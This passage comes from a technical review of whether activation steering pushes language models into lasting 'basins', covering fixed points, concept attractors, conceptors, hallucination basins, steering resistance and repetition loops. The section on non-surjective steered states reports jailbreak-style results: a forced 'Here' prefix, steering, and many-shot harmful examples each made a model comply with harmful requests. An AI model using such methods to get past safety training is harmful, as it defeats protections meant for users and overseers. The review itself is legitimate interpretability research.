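The dips also describe only one block of layers. The tanh rule squeezes the same region at every step, so a dip after one step is a good guide to where the process ends up. In a model, the next block might stretch the region that the previous one compressed. The gradual recovery of synthetic activations suggests that the layers reinforce one another to some extent, but it doesn't show that a language or refusal basin persists to the last layer.

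Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, looked for something closer to ordinary fixed points in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Adding a vector to an activation changes the activation's direction only if part of the vector is perpendicular to it. They searched for directions in which this perpendicular part was at most 5% of the layer's update, so that the layer barely turns an activation pointing that way. They then calculated whether small deviations from each direction would shrink or grow.

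If deviations shrink in every direction, the point resembles an attractor. If they all grow, it resembles a repeller. A saddle is a mixture, like a mountain pass, where a ball rolls down toward the middle from the slopes on either side but then rolls away along the road. The results were:

| Part of the layer | Attractor-like | Saddle-like | Repeller-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 15 | 73 | 12 |
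| Feedforward only | 8 | 118 | 14 |
| Both | 8 | 116 | 16 |

With both parts included, only 8 of 140 candidates looked like attractors. Mudarisov and colleagues also found that attention often makes the activations of different tokens point in more similar directions, while feedforward blocks often spread them out again. They suggest that feedforward blocks preserve variety mainly through saddles, not by creating many attractors.

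They warn that these labels are descriptive and do not prove stability. The candidates are only approximate, and the calculation replaces attention with a simplified version suited to tokens that point in nearly the same direction. GPT-2 small also has 768 dimensions, which leaves 767 directions in which an activation can turn. If deviations had an independent 99% chance of shrinking in each direction, they would shrink in all 767 only about once in 2,200 cases. A point could therefore count as a saddle even if activations stayed near it after almost any random push.

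The two sets of results are easier to reconcile because the maps of refusal and language show only two directions at a time. A region can look like a basin on such a map even if activations leave it in a direction the map omits.

Mudarisov and colleagues also prove a condition under which a feedforward block would hold activations in a region. In a simplified feedforward block, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, more or less strongly depending on the input. Consider all directions within an angle Δ of the vector that one neuron adds. Nothing can leave this region if, everywhere on its edge,

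m sin Δ > M + C

where m is the lowest strength of that neuron on the edge, M is the largest sideways push from attention, and C adds up the largest possible pushes from all the other neurons. For a region with a radius of 30°, the neuron would have to be more than twice as strong as everything else combined. That is a lot to ask of one neuron among thousands, and Mudarisov and colleagues don't regard it as the typical situation. Even when the condition holds, activations inside the region may keep moving without settling anywhere.

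### Concept attractors

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, start by observing that a model's activations for prompts about the same subject become similar. "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and "What is the significance of Mount Doom?" share few words, but at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B their activations are close together and separate from those for prompts about Star Wars. Programming languages form their clearest groups at layer 19, and natural languages at layer 27.

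They explain this with contracting maps. A map is contracting if it shrinks every distance by at least some constant factor. Repeating one such map takes every start to the same fixed point, and repeating a collection of them (an iterated function system) takes every starting set to one final set, its attractor. Chytas and Singh propose that the layers act in this way on each concept. For each concept, they fit a map of the form

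h → Mh + t

which, repeated several times, should turn the activations at the start of the model into those at the chosen layer. They require the matrix M to be contracting when they fit it.

A one-dimensional example shows a difficulty with this. Suppose the map for Star Wars is x → 0.8x + 1 and the map for Narnia is x → 0.8x − 1. From any starting point, repeating the first map leads to 5 and repeating the second leads to −5. A prompt at x = 0 could therefore end up at either point, depending on which map is applied, so the map must be selected first. A real model passes all prompts through the same layers, and much of the interesting computation is in that selection, which separates concepts without contracting anything.

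The fit is also weak evidence. For activations with 4,096 numbers, M has almost 17 million entries, but seven prompts (the number per fictional world in one of their plots) supply fewer than 29,000 numbers to fit. Even setting M to zero and t to the average activation would give a good fit if the prompts are close together. The fitting procedure also requires contraction, so a contracting result doesn't show that the layers contract.

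In practice, what they call an attractor is the average activation of the example prompts at the layer where the groups are most distinct. Most of their applications add or subtract it, so the method resembles difference of means without the second average. They tried several tasks:

| Task | Use of the average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding facts about a tenth of 200 invented authors | Block answers whose activations resemble it | Overlap with the withheld answers fell from 97.7 to 19.5, and general usefulness from 62.7 to 61.3 |
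| Making toxic text polite | Subtract the average for toxic text at layer 16 | Toxicity fell from 71.6 to 37.7, and word overlap with reference texts from 73.2 to 61.3 |
| Translating code | Add the average for the target language at layer 19 | An AI judge preferred it to difference of means |
| Describing images | Add the activation from the first step at all later steps | Descriptions mentioned fewer objects that were not in the image |
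| Producing training data | Perturb the average for each sample | A small model trained on the data scored 69.3% on yes/no questions, compared with 64.2% for ordinary sampling |

These are useful results for such a simple method, but none of them requires an attractor. Blocking an answer only requires recognising its subject. The image task even counts against the idea that activations stay in these states once they enter them. Chytas and Singh think a model begins near a "visual attractor" and then drifts toward a text-only one, so they keep adding the initial activation to prevent this. It is hard to call the first state an attractor if the model drifts away from it without constant reinforcement.

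Their theoretical description of steering has a similar problem. If x is the state, y the target and f the model's own motion, they write

dx/dt = f(x) + λ(y − x)

The last term pulls the state toward y from every side. If f were zero, y would still be an attractor, because the steering had created it. (In practice they add y without subtracting x, so the push does not aim at a particular point.)

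An experiment on arithmetic in their appendix is more relevant to basins. They gave the model three-digit numbers and used an average activation to make it perform an operation that the prompt did not mention. They compared averages from examples of different lengths:

| Operation | Examples of all lengths | Two-digit examples | Three-digit examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1 | 58% | 61% | 84% |
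| Subtract 2 | 19% | 27% | 43% |
| Add 2 | 51% | 56% | 67% |

The average over all lengths did worst, even compared with examples of the wrong length. Chytas and Singh suggest that it falls between separate attractors. We would expect this if each kind of example had its own basin, but averaging also shrinks vectors. Two vectors of norm 10 that are 60° apart have an average of norm 8.66, which gives a weaker push. Scaling the average up to the norm of the other vectors would show whether it did worst because of its position or its size.

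### Conceptors

An earlier method steers with the shape of a whole set of activations. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, describe the activations for a task as a cloud in the shape of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. From this cloud they compute a matrix, the conceptor:

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

R measures how far the activations extend in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and a is a number called the aperture. Steering multiplies a new activation by C, which keeps the directions in which the cloud of activations is long and shrinks the others.

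A conceptor with aperture a multiplies the component of an activation along each of the ellipsoid's axes by σ/(σ + a⁻²), where σ is the mean squared value of the examples' activations along that axis. With an aperture of 10, it keeps 99% of a component with σ = 1, half of one with σ = 0.01, and 1% of one with σ = 0.0001. This brings activations closer to the region the examples occupy, but once the multiplication stops, they would stay there only if the model's own layers kept them there.

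In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three small chat models. It matched or outperformed adding vectors at layers where the concept takes up several dimensions, and 13% of its outputs were degenerate, compared with 58% for the additive methods. They built each conceptor from both sides of a concept, such as positive and negative sentences. Since C shrinks x and −x equally, such a conceptor can keep the activation within the directions that matter for sentiment but can't by itself move it toward the positive side.

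Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also measured how a steering direction relates to the regions at its two ends. In the Gemma models, the ten main directions of the positive and negative sentences combined contained at least 95% of the difference-of-means vector for sentiment, measured by squared length, but the ten main directions of either set alone contained only about 10%. So most of the vector from one region to the other lies outside the main directions in which either region extends, and the vector gives little information about the shape of the region it leads to.

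### Separate regions in Gemma 3 27B

An exploratory study posted on an online forum looked for distinct regions of activation space, and attraction toward them, in Gemma 3 27B, a larger open model from Google. The study recorded the model's activations on 207 prompts at layer 40 of 62. A clustering program used these activations to sort the prompts into five groups, one of which contained confident factual statements such as "The capital of France is".

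To look for gaps between the groups, the study connected each activation to its eight nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between pairs. For three pairs from different groups, the route was 2.7 to 3 times as long as the straight line. For two pairs from the same group, it was exactly as long. These results are weak evidence of gaps. The same-group pairs had a ratio of exactly 1 because their activations were directly connected. In thousands of dimensions, points also tend to be about equally far apart, so a route with three steps will be roughly three times as long as the straight line even if there is no gap.

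The study then replaced the activation for one prompt with blends of the activations for two prompts and let the model write 30 tokens. In one pair, it blended "The capital of France is" with a description of a cat. The text stayed the same until the blend was half and half, changed at the next step, and did not change after that. When the study blended a request for a story about a lighthouse keeper with the prompt about France, the model named the keeper Paris. But one of the two within-group pairs also switched abruptly, from European capitals to the Nile, so these jumps do not reliably mark the borders between groups.

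Finally, the study started the model from blends near the switching points and followed its activations at layer 40 for 40 tokens. The activations moved closer to the centre of a group about 51% of the time, close to chance, and those that started well inside a group were no more likely to do so. The study concluded that the regions determine how an answer begins but do not attract later activations.

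This does not contradict Finlayson and colleagues, who followed an activation from layer to layer, whereas the Gemma study compared the activations of successive tokens at one layer. The Gemma test may also have been unable to detect an attractor, because its centres were averages over prompts and activations vary with the word the model is processing. A model could stay in storytelling mode for all 40 tokens while its activations changed as it went from "lighthouse" to "the" to a comma, without getting any closer to the average.

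## Whether the model stays where it was pushed

A region of activation space that directly determines only how an answer begins can still affect the rest, because the model generates each new token from the text so far, including its own output. A behaviour that continues after steering stops is therefore not enough evidence of a basin of attraction.

### What can carry an effect forward

A transformer starts each new token from a fresh vector, not from the previous token's activation. After steering stops, it can therefore affect later tokens only through the words already written or through attention to earlier tokens.

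At every layer, the attention block computes two vectors from each token's activation, a key and a value. The keys determine how much each earlier token contributes to a later one, and the values are what it contributes. The program stores both to avoid recomputing them. If an experimenter steers a token at layer 16, that token's keys and values at later layers change, and they stay changed after the steering ends.

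To separate the two routes, one can take the text that the model wrote under steering, feed it to a fresh run without steering, and let the model continue. The words are the same, but the keys and values are new. The opposite test adds the steering vector while the model reads an ordinary answer, then stops. Together with the two obvious cases, this gives four conditions:

| | Stored values from steering | Fresh stored values |
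|---|---|---|
| Words from a steered run | Steer, then stop | Rerun the same text without steering |
| Words from an ordinary run | Steer while the model reads them, then stop | Ordinary run |

Suppose a model keeps refusing in 90% of cases after the push stops, in 85% when it rereads the same words without the stored values, and in 5% when it has only the stored values. The words would then account for nearly all of the continued refusal. There could still be an attractor, but it would be in the text rather than a basin across the layers. To test for one, we could insert a few helpful words into the refusal and see whether the model goes back to refusing.

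The experiment in which a push to one token made Llama refuse to explain the blue sky left both routes open.

### Swapping activations between true and false answers

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) argues that false answers persist because the model is in a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. Akarlar sampled 20 continuations for each of 61 prompts, and 27 of the prompts produced at least two correct and two false continuations. For example, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" led to 3 correct answers and 17 false ones, which typically named Yangon instead of Naypyidaw.

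Akarlar then copied activations from one run into another on the same prompt. One step after the first new token, the latest token's activation at a single layer replaced the corresponding activation in the other run, and the model continued from there. Each layer had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts.

| Swap | Best layer | Average over all layers |
|---|---|---|
| A correct run receives an activation from a false run and turns false | 87.5% (layer 20) | 68.5% |
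| A false run receives an activation from a correct run and turns correct | 33.3% (layer 24) | 16.0% |

The averages are more trustworthy than the peaks. Two other experiments also made the same swap at layer 20. One made 58.3% of the correct runs incorrect, and the other made between 58% and 67% incorrect, depending on the step. The repair rate at layer 20 was 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% in the three experiments.

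Chance can explain both peaks. If trials were independent and every layer had a true rate of 68.5%, the best of 28 layers would reach at least 87.5% slightly more than half the time. The same holds for a true repair rate of 16.0% and a peak of 33.3%. So there is little reason to think layers 20 and 24 are special, and Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory.

Akarlar's argument for asymmetric basins starts from the fact that one prompt can lead to either outcome, and infers from this that the model begins near a boundary. But random sampling produces both outcomes without a boundary whenever the model gives a reasonable probability to both a right and a wrong word. Akarlar also points out that the two kinds of run have identical probabilities before the first word and very different ones after it. The runs have usually written different words by then, which could explain the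 difference.

The next premise is that one swap easily corrupts a correct run, so nothing holds the model on the correct path. To judge this, we need to know how often the same runs go wrong without a swap, but Akarlar's controls cover only the repair direction. In one of them, sampling the prompt again gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. If a swap only made the model draw its answer again, up to 89.6% of the correct runs could turn false. Across all 27 prompts, the original samples were false 55% of the time. The average corruption rate was 68.5%, which lies between 55% and 89.6%.

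Akarlar also argues that the low rate of repair shows something holds false answers in place. A simpler reading is that most disturbances make answers wrong because there are more ways to be wrong than right. If a model had ten equally likely continuations, only one of them correct, and no basins, any disturbance that made it choose again would corrupt 90% of correct runs and repair 10% of false ones.

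Against this reading, activations from a correct run on the same prompt repaired 33.3% of false runs, compared with 12.5% for activations from a correct run on a different prompt. This difference narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.056), even though the higher figure comes from the best of 28 layers. (The table of controls attributes it to layer 20, but the full results give 20.8% there.)

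The last premise is that repair needs a sustained push. When Akarlar swapped activations at layer 20 for four consecutive steps, repairs rose from 3 of 24 trials (12.5%) to 8 of 24 (33.3%), but this increase could easily be chance (p is about 0.17). A single swap at layer 24 had also reached 33.3%, so one swap can work as well as four.

A preliminary experiment by Akarlar comes closer to testing whether a model returns to its earlier state. Akarlar found a direction in the activations that distinguished false answers from correct ones with about 80% accuracy, and removed it during generation. Later layers rebuilt the signal within two or three steps, and the model still gave false answers. The signal may have returned because the activations were still in an attractor's basin, but the later layers could also have computed it again from the prompt and earlier words, which were still in the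 context.

The model's activations before it starts writing also predict how often a prompt leads to false answers, with a correlation of 0.776 at layer 15. Akarlar sees this as a sign that the prompt selects a basin. But the correlation mostly disappears within a single type of prompt, at −0.05 for prompts about invented people and things and −0.20 for prompts with a false premise. The overall correlation seems to arise because the activations reflect the type of prompt, and some types are harder than others.

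Rerunning the model from the first word alone, without the original stored values, would help show what the commitment that Akarlar describes is to. If answers that start with "Yangon" continue the same way with and without those values, the commitment is to the word.

### Steering away from hallucination basins

Cherukuri and Varshney build a steering method from their own account of hallucination basins. Its direction is the difference of means between factual and false answers. What is new is the strength, which depends on two measurements of the current activation. The first is its distance from the centre of the basin. The second is a contraction ratio,

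κ = (distance from the centre at the next layer) / (distance from the centre at this layer).

A ratio below 1 means the activation is moving toward the centre. A small classifier uses the smallest distance and the average ratio to set the steering strength, with the aim of leaving factual answers mostly unchanged.

The method needs factual and false answers to occupy different places. Cherukuri and Varshney measured how well distance from the two averages separates them, and reported the results as AUROC:

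| Model | Short questions (HaluEval) | Summaries (HaluEval) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.727 | 0.508 | 0.607 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.983 | 0.681 | 0.741 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.986 | 0.669 | 0.771 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.984 | 0.663 | 0.738 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.571 | not tested | 0.944 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.704 | not tested | 0.939 |

They attribute the pattern to the number of valid answers. A question with one right answer should produce a compact basin, while a summary should produce none because many different summaries can be good. A misconception should be hard to distinguish from a fact because the model is equally confident in both. The four small models fit this explanation fairly well, but the two larger ones do the opposite, separating misconceptions almost perfectly and short questions poorly.

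Some of the best results also look suspiciously high. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, three of the models reached an AUROC of 1.000 at layer 1 or 3. A model can hardly have combined several facts that early in the network, so the true and false answers in the data probably differ in something superficial, such as length or wording.

Even perfect separation would not establish a basin, since two groups of activations can be far apart without either drawing nearby activations toward it. Cherukuri and Varshney therefore moved factual activations toward the average for false answers and found that the probability of hallucination rose. In most of these tests, though, that probability comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the same two groups, so moving an activation toward the false group has to raise it, whatever the model would have written. They also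 injected the direction during generation, but with only five prompts.

The theory's centre is also different from the point used for steering. The theory uses the average activation for uninformative inputs, while the steering vector uses the average for false answers, so an activation could move toward one and away from the other. Following steered answers after the steering ends would test the theory better than either average, because a basin that traps false answers should pull some of them back.

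### Recovery while the push continues

A model sometimes returns to its topic while it is still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate probabilities, while steering them toward an unrelated SAE feature at every token they wrote. In one case, where the feature concerned body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began by explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sensible explanation.

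McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each feature, so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response wherever the steered model openly restarted and scored every attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt scored higher than the first. The researchers call this Endogenous Steering Resistance. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, all stayed below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses.

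The steering is therefore necessary for the restarts, but they do not depend on SAE features, since vectors made from random Wikipedia articles also produced improved restarts in 3.6% of 278 responses. It is less clear that size explains the difference between models. McKenzie and colleagues steered the large model 41% of the way through its layers and the others between 48% and 62%. They chose the earlier layer partly because it gave clearer examples of recovery, but it also left the model more layers in which to correct the push.

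If the original topic were an attractor, the model should recover more easily from weaker steering. Restarts succeeded most often, 83% of the time, when the steering strength was moderately below its usual level. But at most 2.7% of the about 226 responses at each strength contained a restart, so the 83% probably represents five responses out of six. Much stronger steering led to repetitive text and fewer recoveries.

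McKenzie and colleagues also ran a version of the control that separates the effect of the words from the effect of the stored values. They gave the unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic responses as the beginning of its answer. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. When steering continued, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of its responses to the same prompts, and about half of those restarts were improvements.

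Off-topic words alone can therefore trigger a restart, without the model detecting the push itself. However, the control removes both the push and the altered stored values, so it can't show which of them makes restarts rarer during steering. A third condition, with the push off and the altered values kept, would separate their effects.

In the same control, between 86% and 93% of the unsteered runs did not openly restart. McKenzie and colleagues don't discuss what this implies about persistence. Some of these runs may have returned to the topic without announcing it, which the judge would not count, while others may have kept writing about body positions without any steering. Scoring the ends of those responses would show how often the text alone keeps a model off topic.

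What happens after a restart is harder to explain, because the push is still there. One possibility is that the recent on-topic words help the model stay on topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues compared three conditions for 447 responses in which the model had recovered:

| Steered text | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Started without any on-topic text | 8.7 |
| Started after on-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
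| Written by the model after its own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic words account for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism that the restart activates.

Selection may also explain part of the difference. The 447 responses were chosen because the model had recovered, so their later text was likely to score well, while the continuations in the second condition were not selected for success. A fairer comparison would sample several new continuations from just after each restart, still under steering, and score all of them.

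Some evidence suggests that the model's internal features contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 SAE features that respond differently to answers that match their question and answers that don't. Removing these features reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing similar but randomly chosen features did not reduce successful recoveries. But about half of the 26 were more active on matching answers, and removing either half reduced recoveries, so the features don't seem to simply detect errors.

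Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but did not make the restarts more successful.

This recovery could be a return to an attractor or a reaction to an error in the text. During generation it can be both, because the text is part of the state and a visible error can affect what comes next. The return test measures only whether the process comes back, not how. But an attractor should bring the process back from most small disturbances, and open recovery is rare even in the best model. It also happens only after the model has written a stretch of off-topic text, when there is an error to react to. A reaction to that error therefore explains the restart better than an attractor does.

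### States that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a prompt can almost never bring about exactly the same internal state as steering. This matters because researchers often take steering as evidence about what a model might do by itself. For example, if a vector makes a model give harmful answers, they might infer that a prompt could put the model in the same state.

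Their proof builds on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who found that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero, given random starting weights and ordinary training. There are only finitely many prompts of limited length, so their activations form a finite set of separate points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one point almost surely won't produce another. This also holds for difference-of-means vectors, even though they are computed from the model's own activations. A vector designed to match another prompt's activation at one token would almost surely miss at the next.

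An exact match is a very strict standard. Suppose prompts could produce only numbers with two decimal places, and steering adds one third. The number 0.25 becomes 0.58333…, which no prompt can produce, but 0.58 is only about 0.0033 away. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether steered activations come similarly close to ones that prompts can produce. The proof also does not cover the limited precision with which computers store numbers.

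Their experiments suggest that the nearest matches are not very close, at least in three small models with up to about a billion parameters. They used an algorithm that tries every token at the first position until one gives the right activation, then does the same at each later position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token of every steered prompt. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as if there had been no steering.

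This search considers only prompts of the same length. Another test used longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before a new harmful question. With 32 or more examples, a small Llama model often complied, as it did under steering, but its activations got further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Two sets of activations can therefore lead to similar behaviour without being close together at the layer where the steering is applied.

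None of this rules out basins, because an attractor draws in every point of its basin, including points that no prompt can produce. Under the rule x → tanh(2x), a start at 0.58333 ends up at 0.957, as does one at 0.58. The relevant question is whether steered and prompted activations converge in later layers, which Mishra and colleagues did not test. Their result does mean that we can't assume the model would reach a steered state by itself. That claim needs separate evidence, such as convergence in later layers.

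The rerun control would help here as well. When a fresh run rereads the steered text, its activations all come from that text, so a prompt can produce them. Behaviour that persists in the rerun therefore does not depend on a state that prompts cannot reach, although steering may have been needed to generate the text.

Mishra and colleagues also forced Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its answers with the single word "Here", which raised its compliance with harmful requests from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% under steering. But another version of the model, with additional training against disturbances to its activations, never complied after "Here" and still complied 91.0% of the time under steering. That version would be good for testing persistence, because the first word alone doesn't make it comply. Steering it briefly and then stopping would show more clearly which other effects of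 steering last.

### When to push

If the effects of steering last, steering every token shouldn't be necessary. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which tokens to steer. It fixed the share of tokens each method could steer, along with the direction and strength, so only the timing differed.

Their simpler method, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), steers a token when its activation points least toward the desired behaviour. Their main method, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have fallen short. It sets the probability of steering the current token to

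p₀ + κ_p e + κ_i ē

where e is the current shortfall, ē is the running average, and the other numbers are settings. A probability below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The running average makes CLABS steer more during a long drift than after one stray token.

To show that this feedback is stable, Eshraghi and colleagues assume a simple model of persistence:

next alignment = φ × (current alignment) + (1 − φ)β₀ + g × m + noise

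Alignment measures how far the activation points toward the desired behaviour, β₀ is its usual level without steering, and m is 1 if the current token is steered and 0 otherwise. A steered token raises the next token's alignment by g, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that increase that remains after each later token. If φ = 0.8 and g = 1, the effect of steering one token starts at 1, falls to 0.8 and 0.64 over the next two tokens, and is about 0.11 after ten.

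This equation has only one attractor, the unsteered level β₀, so alignment always drifts back once steering ends. The stability result can't show whether a real model has a second basin, since it assumes there is none.

The experiments steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reduce toxic language or to produce fearful or sad text. When the fewest tokens were steered, CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour two to three times as much as steering random tokens did. For fear and sadness, steering about half of the tokens with CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token. CLABS also did less damage than steering random tokens or all of them. In a test of the toxicity vector on ordinary instructions, Gemma's perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 23.9 when CLABS steered half the tokens, 30.2 when half were chosen at random, and 41.2 when every token was steered.

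In the simple equation, steering half of the tokens should give half of the full shift in alignment. With φ = 0.8 and g = 1, steering every token eventually raises alignment by 5, and steering half of them raises it by 2.5 on average. The much larger share that CLABS achieved could mean that early pushes moved the model into a basin and later ones were redundant. It could also mean that some tokens respond more strongly than others, which is the explanation that Eshraghi and colleagues prefer. The scoring could contribute as well, because the emotion scores come from a classifier of the finished text and can approach their maximum while alignment is still rising. Finally, once the model has written a few fearful sentences, having them in its context may be enough to keep the rest of the text fearful without more steering.

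The record of which tokens CLABS steered could help distinguish these explanations. If the effect fades as the equation assumes, CLABS should need to keep steering at a roughly steady rate throughout a text. If something holds the model in place, CLABS should steer often at the start and rarely after that. The rerun control would then show whether anything besides the words is holding the model there.

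## Repetition: when generated text locks into a loop

Repetition is the clearest case of text that keeps a behaviour going without any steering. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a model continuing an article about a lunar crater wrote that the crater lies on the southern edge of the northern highlands, then repeated the sentence over and over.

### How a sentence makes itself more likely

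If a text contains "I love oranges" and later "I love", the word "oranges" is more likely to come next, probably because the model copies what followed the same words earlier. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this in a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They repeated each of 3,000 sentences up to 100 times and recorded the average probability of its tokens at each repetition.

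After a sentence had occurred once, more than 90% of its tokens were more probable. The average token probability kept rising with further repetitions until it levelled off. This happened even with sentences made of random tokens, but the probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were probable from the start. Models usually generate probable sentences, so their own sentences are especially likely to repeat. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.0.

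An example with invented numbers shows when a loop becomes hard to leave. Suppose that after each sentence a model either repeats it or moves on for good, and that the chance of repeating depends only on how often the sentence has appeared:

| Times the sentence has appeared | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of another repetition | 10% | 30% | 60% | 85% | 95% | 98% |
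| Chance of at least ten more | 1% | 13% | 42% | 69% | 79% | 82% |

After the sentence has appeared once, the model will almost certainly move on soon, but after four occurrences it will probably write the sentence at least ten more times. A model that always takes the most likely option can't leave the loop once the sentence has appeared three times, because from then on the probability of repeating it is above 50%. A model that samples at random eventually leaves, but after the sixth occurrence it writes the sentence another 49 times on average before it does.

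If the ceiling were 90% instead of 98%, that average would be only nine. For a ten-token sentence, a 98% chance of repetition requires a probability of about 99.8% for each token, and a 90% chance requires about 99% for each token. A little more randomness in each token choice can therefore shorten a loop considerably.

With the recent text as its state, this process meets Khona and Fiete's weaker standard for attractors in noisy systems.

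### Which models loop, and how loops begin

Researchers have known about such loops since at least 2018. Holtzman and colleagues soon drew wide attention to them under the name "neural text degeneration", and showed that choosing only very probable words tends to produce generic, repetitive text. Some early remedies added randomness to the choice of words, and others changed how models were trained. Xu, Liu and colleagues, for example, trained their model on artificially repeated sentences so that each repetition would make the next less likely.

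Loops became rarer as models grew and their training data improved, but they have returned in reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from a high-school mathematics competition. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same long sequence at least 20 times. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on a larger model's answers, looped in 30%, while its teacher looped in 4%. A student that learned perfectly would loop as rarely as its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

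They explain one such error with a simple calculation. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to an earlier point 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it divides the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely option. A student that always takes the most likely option goes back, arrives at the same point, and goes back again.

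This loop can occur even if the probability of going back stays the same. At a temperature of 1, the student would still move forward 70% of the time, however often it had gone back, so it would eventually leave the loop. Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial path-finding task. In ordinary training, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant during a loop. When they made 0.1% of the training examples endless loops, the probability rose toward 1 as the loop continued. A very small share of repetitive examples may therefore be enough to teach a model to keep repeating.

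Real reasoning models show a similar rise, with next-token probabilities that look fairly normal at the start of a loop and become more concentrated as the text repeats. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes the same kind of build-up in models that listen and speak at the same time. The word that dominates a loop becomes more frequent before the loop begins. In another experiment, the more times the researchers inserted "purple", a word that had not come up in the conversation, the more often the models said it in the next 20 seconds.

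### Features that produce repetition

If a model has features specific to repetition, an experimenter could start or stop a loop by steering them. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for such SAE features in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They first looked for the layers that promote repetition most. Given a text such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack", they measured how much each layer raised the score of "Jack" above that of an alternative such as "Jackson". Middle and final layers contributed most. In each model, they chose two layers and strengthened the features in them one at a time while the model answered questions. They called a feature a repetition feature if the answers reached a repeat score of 0.4. This score is roughly the share of words that occur more than once, so "the cat and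 the dog" would score 0.4 if every word counted equally.

On questions that ask for a list, strengthening or suppressing all the repetition features in a layer gave these scores:

| Model and layer | Unsteered | Random features strengthened | Repetition features strengthened | Repetition features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
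| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The scores in the fourth column are high partly because Yao and colleagues chose the features for raising that score. Suppressing the features, which is a fairer test, lowered the score on list questions in every layer, but by at most 0.03 on simple factual questions, where the models repeated little to begin with. The results include no comparison with suppressing random features, which might also have lowered the score. In Gemma and GPT-2, though not in Llama, sampling from the most probable words reduced repetition on list questions about as much as suppression did.

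The features mostly concern names, times and mathematics. One in Gemma responds to the name "Tom" and another to the colour red. Constantly steering toward "Tom" could make a model repeat "Tom" even if the feature has no role in ordinary loops. Xie also saw single-word repetition from constant SAE steering. Steering with random features at the same strength had little effect, so the selected features do differ from random ones, but perhaps only in how strongly they favour particular words.

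Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, studied loops that arose without steering. They compared individual neurons' activity before and after repetition began, in three English models and one Japanese model, and found neurons that become strongly active once the text repeats. Their approach avoids the problem with "Tom", but a neuron could be active because the text repeats without helping to prolong the repetition. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their findings as showing that middle layers detect repeated patterns and higher layers strengthen copying. Each repetition would then help cause the next. But *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) argues that distinct mechanisms sustain repetition, so one steering direction may not stop every loop.

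### A fixed point in diffusion models

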